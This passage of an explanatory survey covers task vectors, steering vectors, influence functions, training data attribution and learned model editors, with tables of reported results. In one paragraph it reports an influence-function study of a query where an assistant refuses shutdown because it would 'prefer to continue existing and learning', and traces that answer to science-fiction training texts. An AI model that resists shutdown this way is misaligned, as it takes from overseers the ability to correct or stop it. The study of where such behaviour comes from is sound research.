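Adding this task vector to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it should make the model worse at the task, which is useful if the task is undesirable.

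To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector, scaled by a factor chosen on validation data, from the original model's weights. The table shows the share of toxic texts among 1,000 generated by each model, and each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
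| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to increase the loss on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Training directly against toxic text destroyed the model's ability to write.

Task vectors can also be added. For image classifiers, adding two of them to one model gave 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate fine-tuned models, and adding all eight gave 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, which may help explain why they interfered so little.

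In a single layer, adding weights is the same as adding shifts in activations:

(W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)a = Wa + ΔW₁a + ΔW₂a

The non-linear functions between layers break this equality in a whole network, but *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that it still holds approximately. Combining the activations of two models, each with one task vector added, approximates the activations of a single model with both added.

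### From task vectors to steering vectors

If a task vector shifts activations in a regular way, we can try to replace it with a steering vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, add a task vector to the weights with strength s and calculate how quickly a layer's activation h changes as s rises from zero. They then average over many prompts:

v = average of dh/ds at s = 0

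This involves two approximations. The real change in activation may not be proportional to s, and a single average vector replaces shifts that differ between inputs. The gradient step above shows the second problem, since it moved the output by (−0.25, 0.5) for one input and not at all for another. Adding the average, (−0.125, 0.25), to both outputs would give the first only half its shift and change the second, which the gradient step left unchanged.

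Kunda and colleagues bound the first error using the second derivatives of h, which measure how sharply h curves as s changes. They also develop a way of combining task vectors that keeps this curvature low.

Their experiments used three styles that a model can combine: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. A classifier checked whether the answers had the requested styles. The table gives the success rate, averaged over the styles and three models.

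| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Task vectors added to the weights | 78.2 |
| Low-curvature combination, added to the weights | 79.9 |
| Steering vectors made from the task vectors | 42.6 |
| Steering vectors made from the low-curvature combination | 46.4 |
| Best other steering method tested | 30.3 |
| CAA | 27.4 |

The steering vectors lose almost half of the weight edits' effect, partly because they were applied at only one layer, while the weight edits covered all layers. They still beat the other steering methods on average, but mostly because of one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, where they reached 64.7% and the next best method reached 25.4%. On Gemma 4 E2B, the figures were 32.0% and 31.3%. The method also requires fine-tuning for each style first, and avoiding fine-tuning is one of the main attractions of steering.

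### Editing a matrix along its strongest direction

Task vectors, LoRRA and contrastive steering all need examples of the behaviour. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (ICML 2026), chooses an edit from the weights alone. The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

The p and q vectors have length 1, and the parts are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. The first part adds σ₁(q₁ · a) to the output along p₁. Deleting this part has the same effect as removing the direction p₁ from the layer's output, and shrinking it removes that direction partially. A spectral weight edit of this kind is therefore also an activation edit, with a direction that comes from the matrix itself.

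In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion weights, Noël traced sycophancy mainly to the strongest part of a single MLP matrix. Compressing that part made models choose the sycophantic answer less often in forced-choice questions, and amplifying it produced sycophancy on neutral inputs. A signal-to-noise ratio computed from each layer's weights identifies the matrix to edit and the maximum safe strength of the edit. In Gemma 4 E2B, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

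Aggressive compression also affected other abilities, which is unsurprising because the strongest part of a matrix responds to many kinds of input. Forced-choice results also need to be confirmed in ordinary conversation, since the two kinds of test didn't always agree in the CAA experiments on sycophancy.

### Why do strong edits harm coherence?

Xu and colleagues write weight edits, LoRA and steering vectors in one formula:

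u = (W + m₁ΔW)a + (c + m₂Δc)

A steering vector changes only the bias, so m₁ is zero. LoRA changes only the matrix, by a low-rank ΔW, and ordinary fine-tuning of the layer can change both. This notation gives every method an adjustable strength, so we can compare what happens as each edit grows.

For each prompt, Xu and colleagues take two matching answers, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, the two measures are

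preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose the probabilities of the two answers are 0.3 and 0.1 before an edit, and 0.18 and 0.02 after it. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20, while utility falls from −0.41 to −1.39. The model favours the concept more strongly after the edit, but is less likely to give either answer.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all three kinds of edit produced curves of similar shape. Preference rose roughly in proportion to the strength, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Utility can fall even when the text stays coherent, because the model may have moved its probability to a third answer that is as good as the other two.

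Xu and colleagues explain the fall by assuming that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that later layers handle activations less well the further they are from it. In their model, utility depends on

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

This is 1 at m₀, where the edited activation is back on the manifold, and decreases on either side of m₀. The fitted curves explained over 95% of the variation in both measures for most combinations of method and dataset.

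A good fit is weak evidence here because the formula has eight adjustable numbers and can match many curves with a single peak. Six are the values of m₀, L and p, which are separate for positive and negative strengths, and the other two are constants needed for utility. Xu and colleagues assume that distance from the manifold causes the decline, but their evidence is these curves, and they don't measure the distance.

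Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through these averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one day to another.

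When the path followed the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. On a straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, so the straight path passes through a region where normal answers never fall. Months, letters and ages gave similar results.

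This supports the idea that leaving the usual region makes outputs unnatural. But these tasks have a simple order and short answers, and the experiment didn't test weight edits or long texts.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers some evidence on longer answers from Qwen3.6-27B. At higher strengths, uniform steering raised the model's cross-entropy as a judge found its answers less coherent. Two methods that shifted the activations in a more controlled way avoided this further rise. The result fits the manifold account, but also the simpler explanation that larger changes do more damage.

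Normalisation could produce the same curves without any assumption about a manifold. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention layer and MLP. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), a strength of 100 gives (103, 4), which points almost exactly along v. Later layers then receive nearly the same vector for every input. This would make the answer less related to the prompt and would also explain why preference levels off. A very strong low-rank weight edit has a similar effect, because its output can only point in a few directions. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by comparing edits of equal size that leave activations at different distances from the normal ones.

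SPLIT, the practical method Xu and colleagues built on their analysis, doesn't depend on the answer. It trains an edit to keep both reference answers likely, with the one expressing the target concept more likely by at least a minimum margin. The table shows scores on ten AxBench concepts, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Edit | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference in means, no training | 1.06 | 1.00 |
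| One weight matrix and its bias, trained with SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| LoRA, trained with SPLIT | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Steering vector, trained with SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.65 |

A constant vector can't adapt to the input, but it did as well as LoRA when both were trained with the same objective. Another recent objective, RePS, did slightly better than SPLIT for both kinds of weight edit on Gemma. In the original AxBench experiments, a fixed vector trained on the desired text scored almost zero, so how a vector is trained and scaled can matter more than whether we edit activations or weights.

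## What do gradients reveal about a model and its training data?

An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the weights. By comparing two examples' gradients, we can estimate how training on one would affect the model's loss on the other. Researchers use such comparisons for training data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to the training texts that produced it. The methods in this section use fixed formulas to compare gradients, whereas GradMetaNet learns how to process them.

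### From one gradient step to a change in loss

Suppose a model with weights θ takes one gradient step on a training example z. The weights move by −η∇L_z, where η is the learning rate and ∇L_z is the gradient of the loss on z. For any small movement d, the loss on another example q changes by about ∇L_q · d, because each entry of ∇L_q is the rate at which that loss changes with one weight. Putting the two together gives

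change in L_q ≈ −η ∇L_q · ∇L_z

The step therefore lowers the loss on q if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative.

In our small network, the training example (1, 1) has hidden activations a = (1, 2) and signal g = (0.5, −1). As the query q we take the input (1, 0), which has hidden activations (2, 1) and output (2, 0.5). If its target is (1, 1), its signal is (1, −0.5). We train only W, so the dot product of the gradients is the product of two short ones:

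(g · g′)(a · a′) = 1 × 4 = 4

With η = 0.01, the formula predicts that the query's loss will fall by 0.04, and the actual fall is 0.039. With η = 0.1, the predicted fall is 0.4 but the actual fall is 0.3, because the gradient changes during the step and the formula uses only its starting value. If the query's target were (3, 0) instead, its signal and the dot product would change sign, and the step with η = 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.041.

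### Influence functions

Later training steps can undo or amplify the effect of an earlier one. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, therefore estimate how the final weights would differ if one example had counted slightly more in the training loss.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and let θ* be the weights that minimise it. If we give example z an extra weight ε, the gradient of the new total has to be zero at the new minimum:

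∇J(θ) + ε∇L_z(θ) = 0

Near θ*, the first term is approximately H(θ − θ*). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

θ − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L_z

change in L_q ≈ −ε ∇L_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_z

Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/N removes the example.

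This formula differs from the earlier one only by the factor H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian. It corrects for the rest of the training data, whose loss rises faster when the weights move in some directions than in others. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the query's gradient are 3 and 1, so by that measure the first example matters more. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.3 and 2, so the second matters more, because the other examples constrain the first weight so strongly that one extra example barely moves it.

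For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian H has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. It may also lack a useful inverse, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions. Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of the weights. This rules out negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small positive curvature in every direction. If λ is very large instead, it outweighs G, and the ranking of examples is the same as with the plain dot product.

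G is as large as H, but the outer-product form of gradients makes it manageable. A method called K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's activations and signals are independent. It then needs only two small matrices per layer, the average of aaᵀ, called A, and the average of ggᵀ, called S. For a layer of width 4,096, these have 16.8 million entries each, while the layer's part of G has 281 trillion. Without damping, the layer's term for two single-token examples becomes

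(g′ᵀS⁻¹g)(a′ᵀA⁻¹a)

This is the same product of two short dot products as before, with a correction inside each. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by making another pass over the data to measure the curvature along K-FAC's directions more accurately.

### The first tests on large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million weights. For each prompt and completion, they looked for training sequences that made the completion more likely.

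Computing a gradient for every training sequence would have taken as much computation as pretraining the model. For some queries, they considered only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this filter misses any influence between texts with different wording. So they also scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, and compressed the query gradients so that they could process many queries in one scan.

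In one query, an assistant refuses to be shut down because it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but covered unrelated subjects. For the largest, the top sequence came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to lose its human company, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-play comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. They analysed pretrained models, so their results concern how the model became able to give this answer, not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

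No single training sequence had much influence on a completion. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of the sequence to the training data multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7. None of the eight plotted queries had a sequence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare, so the models had probably learned these completions from many texts. Influence also depended on word order, and fell to nearly zero if phrases related to the completion came before phrases related to the prompt.

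Influence scores can also be split by layer and token, because K-FAC treats layers separately and a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens. On average, influence was spread evenly over the layers, and the middle layers had the most abstract matches. Token scores are harder to interpret, because a token's activations contain information from earlier tokens and its signal contains information from later ones. For example, a high score at a full stop may be due to the sentence before it.

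### Do influence scores predict retraining?

Influence functions predict how removing a training example would change a model. Researchers can test a prediction by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the result with the prediction. Influence functions pass this test for simple models such as logistic regression, but Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that they often fail it for neural networks.

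Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace the mismatch to five sources. Three are differences between the question that retraining answers and the one that influence functions answer:

- Retraining starts from the original random weights, while influence functions start from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the weights close to where they are.
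- Retraining continues to improve an unfinished model on all its data, which has nothing to do with the removed example.

The other two differences are real errors, one from the first-order approximation and one from inverting the matrix approximately. In most of the networks tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the first three differences.

They conclude that influence functions accurately answer a local question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It asks which weights minimise

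mismatch with the current predictions + ε L_z(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

where θ_s are the trained weights. In other words, how would the model change if we pushed it to fit one example better or worse while otherwise keeping its predictions and weights about the same? The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with measured changes in test loss after removing single examples from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

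| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | Local question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

This defends the mathematics well, and the local answer may be enough for finding mislabelled examples. But someone who wants to know whether deleting some texts would remove a behaviour is asking about retraining. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched the PBRF better than the plain dot product did, but they say they did not test how well the PBRF reflects what happens in training. Researchers still use the PBRF as the reference, for example in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026).

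The results for language models have also been mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One explanation they give, beyond approximation error, is that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025) reported a more positive result. It planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often than when simpler baselines chose which examples to remove.

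### Following the whole training run

Part of the disagreement with retraining comes from chance. Two runs on the same data give different models if the starting weights or the order of the data differ, and no method can predict that difference from the data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes both and estimates how that particular run would have ended with different data. It backpropagates through every training step to compute a metagradient, which gives the rate at which the final loss on a query changes with the weight given to each training example.

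MAGIC predicts what a model's loss would be if some of its training data were removed. To test this, the model is retrained without a random 1% of the data, and again without other random subsets. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. MAGIC scored 0.97 for Gemma 2B fine-tuned on instructions, where earlier methods did no better than chance.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models and 50 queries.

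| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | a few segments of the training run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | the final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC is the most accurate of the four methods but the hardest to apply, because it needs the intermediate states of training. Outsiders therefore can't use it to study the pretraining of models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the final weights, but they can use it on their own fine-tuning runs. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 130 million tokens, most of them from a dataset of hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003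 for a random 10%. Each of MAGIC's metagradients covers only one query, a limitation that *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to overcome. TrackStar is the least accurate of the four but scales furthest. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied it to an 8-billion-weight model and its pretraining data of 160 billion tokens.

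MAGIC's accuracy in fine-tuning doesn't carry over to long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew until 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of these numbers prevented the overflow, but the scores then had a correlation of only about 0.2 with retraining. Over four separate 100-step stretches in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. The plain dot product at a single checkpoint had a correlation near zero on the same stretches, so this one-step formula is inaccurate even over 100 steps.

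The rankings of individual blocks of text were also specific to one run. When the random seed, batch size or optimiser changed, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. Even a perfect ranking for one run may therefore be almost useless for predicting which examples would matter in another.

Patterns for whole types of data were stable. Worked examples of arithmetic were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, which suggests their individual effects are large but often cancel out. After eight passes over the data with all worked examples removed, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was removed instead. However, the worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the format.

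### What do the influential examples contain?

Influence scores might find the right kind of text even if they don't predict the size of its effect. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this by pretraining GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, they checked whether the ten most influential sentences contained that pattern or fact.

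Sentences such as "There are few cars" were the easiest to trace, with up to 86% of the top ten training examples showing the same pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached 30%, while keyword search reached 100%. For facts, influence methods reached at most 35%, but keyword search did worse. K-FAC was the most consistent influence method, and the plain dot product was always the weakest.

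Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" isn't reflexive but could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. A model may learn some facts from sentences that mention only one, but a method that only matches names could produce the same result.

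Retraining without the influential sentences helps to separate these explanations. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) did this for grammar with 270 models. Removing influential sentences that didn't contain the grammatical pattern itself reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. So some indirect evidence does help models learn the pattern, although the influence scores don't predict how much removing it will reduce accuracy.

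### Using influence to choose examples for steering

Steering methods usually weight every example text equally, however well it expresses the concept. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) instead uses influence functions to give more weight to the texts that express the concept best. A text scores highly if training on it would strengthen the concept while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

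They first define the concept by pairs of completions for the same prompt. For example, "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" can continue with "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". For each pair, they take the average log-probability per token of the completion with the concept, subtract that of the other completion, and compute the gradient of the difference. They scale these gradients to equal length and average them to get q. The influence of a text z is then

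−qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L_z

They compute this with EK-FAC for the MLP weights of each layer separately, so a text can have a high weight at one layer and a low weight at another. Within a layer, they standardise the scores to s₁, s₂, … and turn them into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(s_i/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)

As the temperature τ falls, the weights go from nearly equal to almost entirely on the top-scoring text. With two texts, the standardised scores are 1 and −1, and τ = 1 gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the texts' activations are 4 and 0, this weighting raises their average from 2 to about 3.5.

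The method steers with an affine edit instead of a fixed vector. For each coordinate of the activations, it sorts the values from neutral texts and from concept texts, matches them in order, and fits a straight line that maps the neutral values to the concept values. Influence weights shift the target toward the texts with the highest scores. To suppress a concept, the method maps weighted concept texts to neutral ones. Dixon and colleagues added the weights to the existing methods AcT, which fits each line directly, and LinEAS, which trains all the lines together.

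They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on three tasks. The first was to suppress toxic language, using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. The second was to make the model write about one of seven simple concepts, such as a church or a balloon. A language model judged the output on both tasks. The third was TruthfulQA, scored by the share of probability the model gave to true answers. The table gives percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

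| Model and method | Toxic text | MMLU after toxicity steering | Concept present | MMLU after concept steering | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no steering | 34.4 | 55.0 | 1.8 | 54.9 | 33.6 |
| Gemma, AcT | 8.3 | 52.4 | 70.8 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma, AcT weighted | 3.1 | 43.8 | 72.1 | 26.7 | 48.2 |
| Gemma, LinEAS | 9.5 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma, LinEAS weighted | 1.8 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 48.9 | 35.6 |
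| Llama, no steering | 26.8 | 56.2 | 3.5 | 55.7 | 39.6 |
| Llama, AcT | 25.7 | 51.7 | 25.1 | 43.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama, AcT weighted | 17.7 | 27.6 | 2.9 | 28.9 | 47.4 |
| Llama, LinEAS | 10.1 | 55.4 | 28.7 | 49.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama, LinEAS weighted | 5.2 | 55.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 40.1 |

Weighting helped most with LinEAS on toxicity. It cut toxic text by about half in Llama and by four fifths in Gemma, without lowering MMLU scores any further. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly in Gemma, from 32.4 to 34.6, and fell slightly in Llama. The gains were smaller on two public sets of prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. Llama's share of toxic replies fell from 4.7% to 3.9% on one and from 11.5% to 9.7% on the other.

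In the concept test, weighting AcT lowered both models' MMLU accuracy to near chance and raised Llama's perplexity from 24 to about 185,000. Llama's output was so disrupted that it mentioned the concept less often than without steering. Leaving the first and last layers alone helped Gemma: its MMLU accuracy recovered from 26.7% to 36.4%, and the concept still appeared 70% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, weighting AcT raised the probability of true answers in both models. Its effect on the share of questions where the model ranked the correct answer first depended on the amount of data. With 32 pairs of examples, weighting raised that share from 24.5% to 27.8% in Gemma and from 27.4% to 30.1% in Llama. With 1,024 pairs, it made no difference in Gemma and lowered the share from 28.4% to 26.4% in Llama.

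Some of these gains may come from stronger steering rather than better examples, since concentrating on the most extreme texts can move activations further. Comparing the methods at equal perplexity or MMLU would help settle this, which Dixon and colleagues leave to future work. The toxicity results for LinEAS are the most convincing because MMLU stayed the same.

They also compared the influence ranking with one that takes less compute and needs no gradients, which scores each text by its projection onto the difference in means between the two kinds of completion. Researchers also use such projections to screen training data. For toxicity in Gemma, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.317 across texts and 0.504 across layers. The influence ranking's correlation with gradient size across texts was only 0.079, so large gradients alone don't explain it.

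Gradients therefore contain information that this simple projection misses. Dixon and colleagues didn't steer with weights from the projection-based ranking, so their results don't show whether that information improves steering. If those weights worked equally well, there would be little reason to compute gradients and curvature for steering.

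## Can a network learn to read and rewrite gradients?

Influence functions compare gradients with a fixed formula. A network can also learn what to do with a gradient by training on examples of the desired result. Researchers have mostly used this idea for model editing, the correction of a single fact in a language model without retraining it.

Suppose a model still names Theresa May as the UK's prime minister and we want it to say Boris Johnson. A single example contains no information about what should stay the same, so fine-tuning the model on that one question until the answer changes often alters unrelated answers, or fixes only the exact wording it trained on. A model editor is a second network that learns from many practice corrections how to turn the gradient of a correction into a more precise weight change.

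### KnowledgeEditor

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, built an editor called KnowledgeEditor. It reads the question, the old answer and the new answer as text. For each weight matrix it then computes a scaling matrix S, an offset matrix B and a number s between 0 and 1:

ΔW = s (S ⊙ dL/dW + B)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In our small network, the gradient of W had rows (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2). If s = 1, B is zero, and both rows of S are (−0.1, 0), then the change has rows (−0.05, 0) and (0.1, 0). This is an ordinary gradient step on the first column that leaves the second unchanged. S and B are outer products, which keeps the editor small enough to train.

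During training, the editor has to make the new answer likely while keeping the model's output probabilities for other inputs nearly unchanged. De Cao and colleagues also tried replacing the second requirement with a limit on the size of the weight change. The table shows percentages for BART, a question-answering model with 139 million weights. The last column uses human-written paraphrases.

| Method | Gives the new answer | Keeps other answers | New answer for paraphrases |
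|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100.0 | 67.6 | 98.8 |
| Fine-tuning the first layer | 98.7 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor, limit on weight change | 99.1 | 46.7 | 99.2 |
| KnowledgeEditor, limit on output change | 94.7 | 98.7 | 92.1 |
| The same, also trained on paraphrases | 94.1 | 98.6 | 94.5 |

A small change in the weights can alter many answers, so the limit has to apply to the outputs. The editor also needed the gradient, because a version without it learned far too slowly. It mainly changed the query and key matrices of the attention layers, even though the raw gradients were largest in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer.

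### MEND

KnowledgeEditor rescales the whole gradient matrix. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, instead rewrote the two vectors that make up a token's gradient, the activations a and the backpropagated signal g. Their editor, MEND, turns these into new vectors ã and g̃, and the edit is

W ← W − r g̃ãᵀ

where r is a learned step size. For a layer of width 4,096, even a simple linear map from the full gradient matrix to two new vectors would need about 137 billion weights. MEND's input is only 8,192 numbers long.

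The two vectors have different jobs. As with an ordinary gradient step, the change in the output for new activations b is

−r g̃(ã · b)

So g̃ sets the direction of the change, and ã determines which inputs it affects. In the earlier example, with a = (1, 2), g = (0.5, −1) and r = 0.1, a gradient step also changed the output for the activations (1, 0). If the editor keeps g but replaces a with (0, 2), the output for (1, 0) stays the same, while the output for the training input still changes by (−0.2, 0.4), compared with (−0.25, 0.5) for the original step.

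MEND learns such replacements from practice corrections. Each training step takes a question with its new answer, a paraphrase and an unrelated question, edits the model, and computes

loss = −0.1 log p(new answer | paraphrase) + KL

KL measures how much the edit changed the output probabilities for the unrelated question. Backpropagating this loss through the edited model updates the editor, while the original model's weights stay fixed. Training the editor takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with over 10 billion weights.

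The editor starts by returning a and g unchanged apart from normalisation, so its first edits resemble ordinary gradient steps. It normalises its inputs because they can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. On a small GPT-2 model, edits succeeded 86% of the time with both features, 27% without this starting point and 2% without normalisation.

The table shows success rates for larger models, averaged over the original wording and its variations. The GPT models had to continue a passage with ten chosen tokens, and the T5 models had to answer questions.

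| Editor | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | GPT-J, 6 billion | T5-XL, 2.8 billion | T5-XXL, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

MEND's advantage was clearest on the GPT models, where fine-tuning also raised perplexity on other text three to four times as much as MEND did. On T5-XXL, fine-tuning did almost as well as MEND, and neither noticeably harmed the model's other answers.

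MEND is also fast. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), it made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME, which runs a separate optimisation for each fact, took over 12 hours. But MEND's edits succeed less often when many are made at once. It rewrites the gradient of each correction separately and adds up the results. On BART, Mitchell and colleagues found that 98% of edits succeeded when made alone, 78% when 75 were made at once, and 67% when 125 were.

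An edit can also change answers to related questions that should stay the same. After MEND corrected a small T5 model's answer for the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice president. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the unrelated questions used in training were too easy, so the editor never had to learn such fine distinctions.

### Do the edits hold up in use?

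*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that most tests of model editing gave the edited model help it wouldn't have in normal use. When the correct answer was "Horacio Coppola", the tests supplied "Horacio" before asking for "Coppola", even if the model would have written something else. They also cut the output to the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors that followed.

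Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had a language model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of successful edits on zsRE, a standard set of questions, and QAEdit, a new set of questions that each model had originally answered wrongly. The last column gives results for a simple fine-tuning method.

| Model and questions | MEND, usual test | MEND, free writing | Fine-tuning, free writing |
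|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, zsRE | 96.7 | 28.8 | 56.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, QAEdit | 94.2 | 33.3 | 61.1 |
| Mistral 7B, zsRE | 97.7 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| Mistral 7B, QAEdit | 90.3 | 54.4 | 56.2 |

The learned editor beat fine-tuning in only one of the four cases. When Yang and colleagues made edits one after another, average success across editing methods fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits. A trained editor like MEND has an extra difficulty because it learned from the original model's gradients, and each edit moves the model further from the original.

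Two later methods, *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) and *HiEdit* (2026), use reinforcement learning to handle long series of edits. Like MEND, both turn the two gradient vectors into two new ones.

A model may also repeat a new fact without being able to use it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether edits carried over to related facts. On GPT-2, MEND did better than ROME and its successor MEMIT on facts that follow logically from the edit, but worse on questions that combine the edit with another fact.

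*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) trains an editor for this. MEND trains its editor so that the edited model can answer a paraphrased question, while PropMEND trains its editor so that the model can answer questions that follow from the new fact, such as when the new prime minister was born. The table gives the percentage of questions that a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion weights answered correctly. The first column covers questions whose answer appears in the sentence that states the new fact, and the second covers questions that require the model to combine the new fact with something it already knows.

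| Method | Answer in the new sentence | Answer not in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| MEMIT, better version | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| No edit, new sentence placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |

MEND's edits did not improve the scores in the second column. When both methods used the same training facts and edited the same layers, MEND scored 8.2 and PropMEND 19.3, so most of the improvement comes from PropMEND's new training objective. However, PropMEND did no better on these questions than putting the sentence in the prompt.

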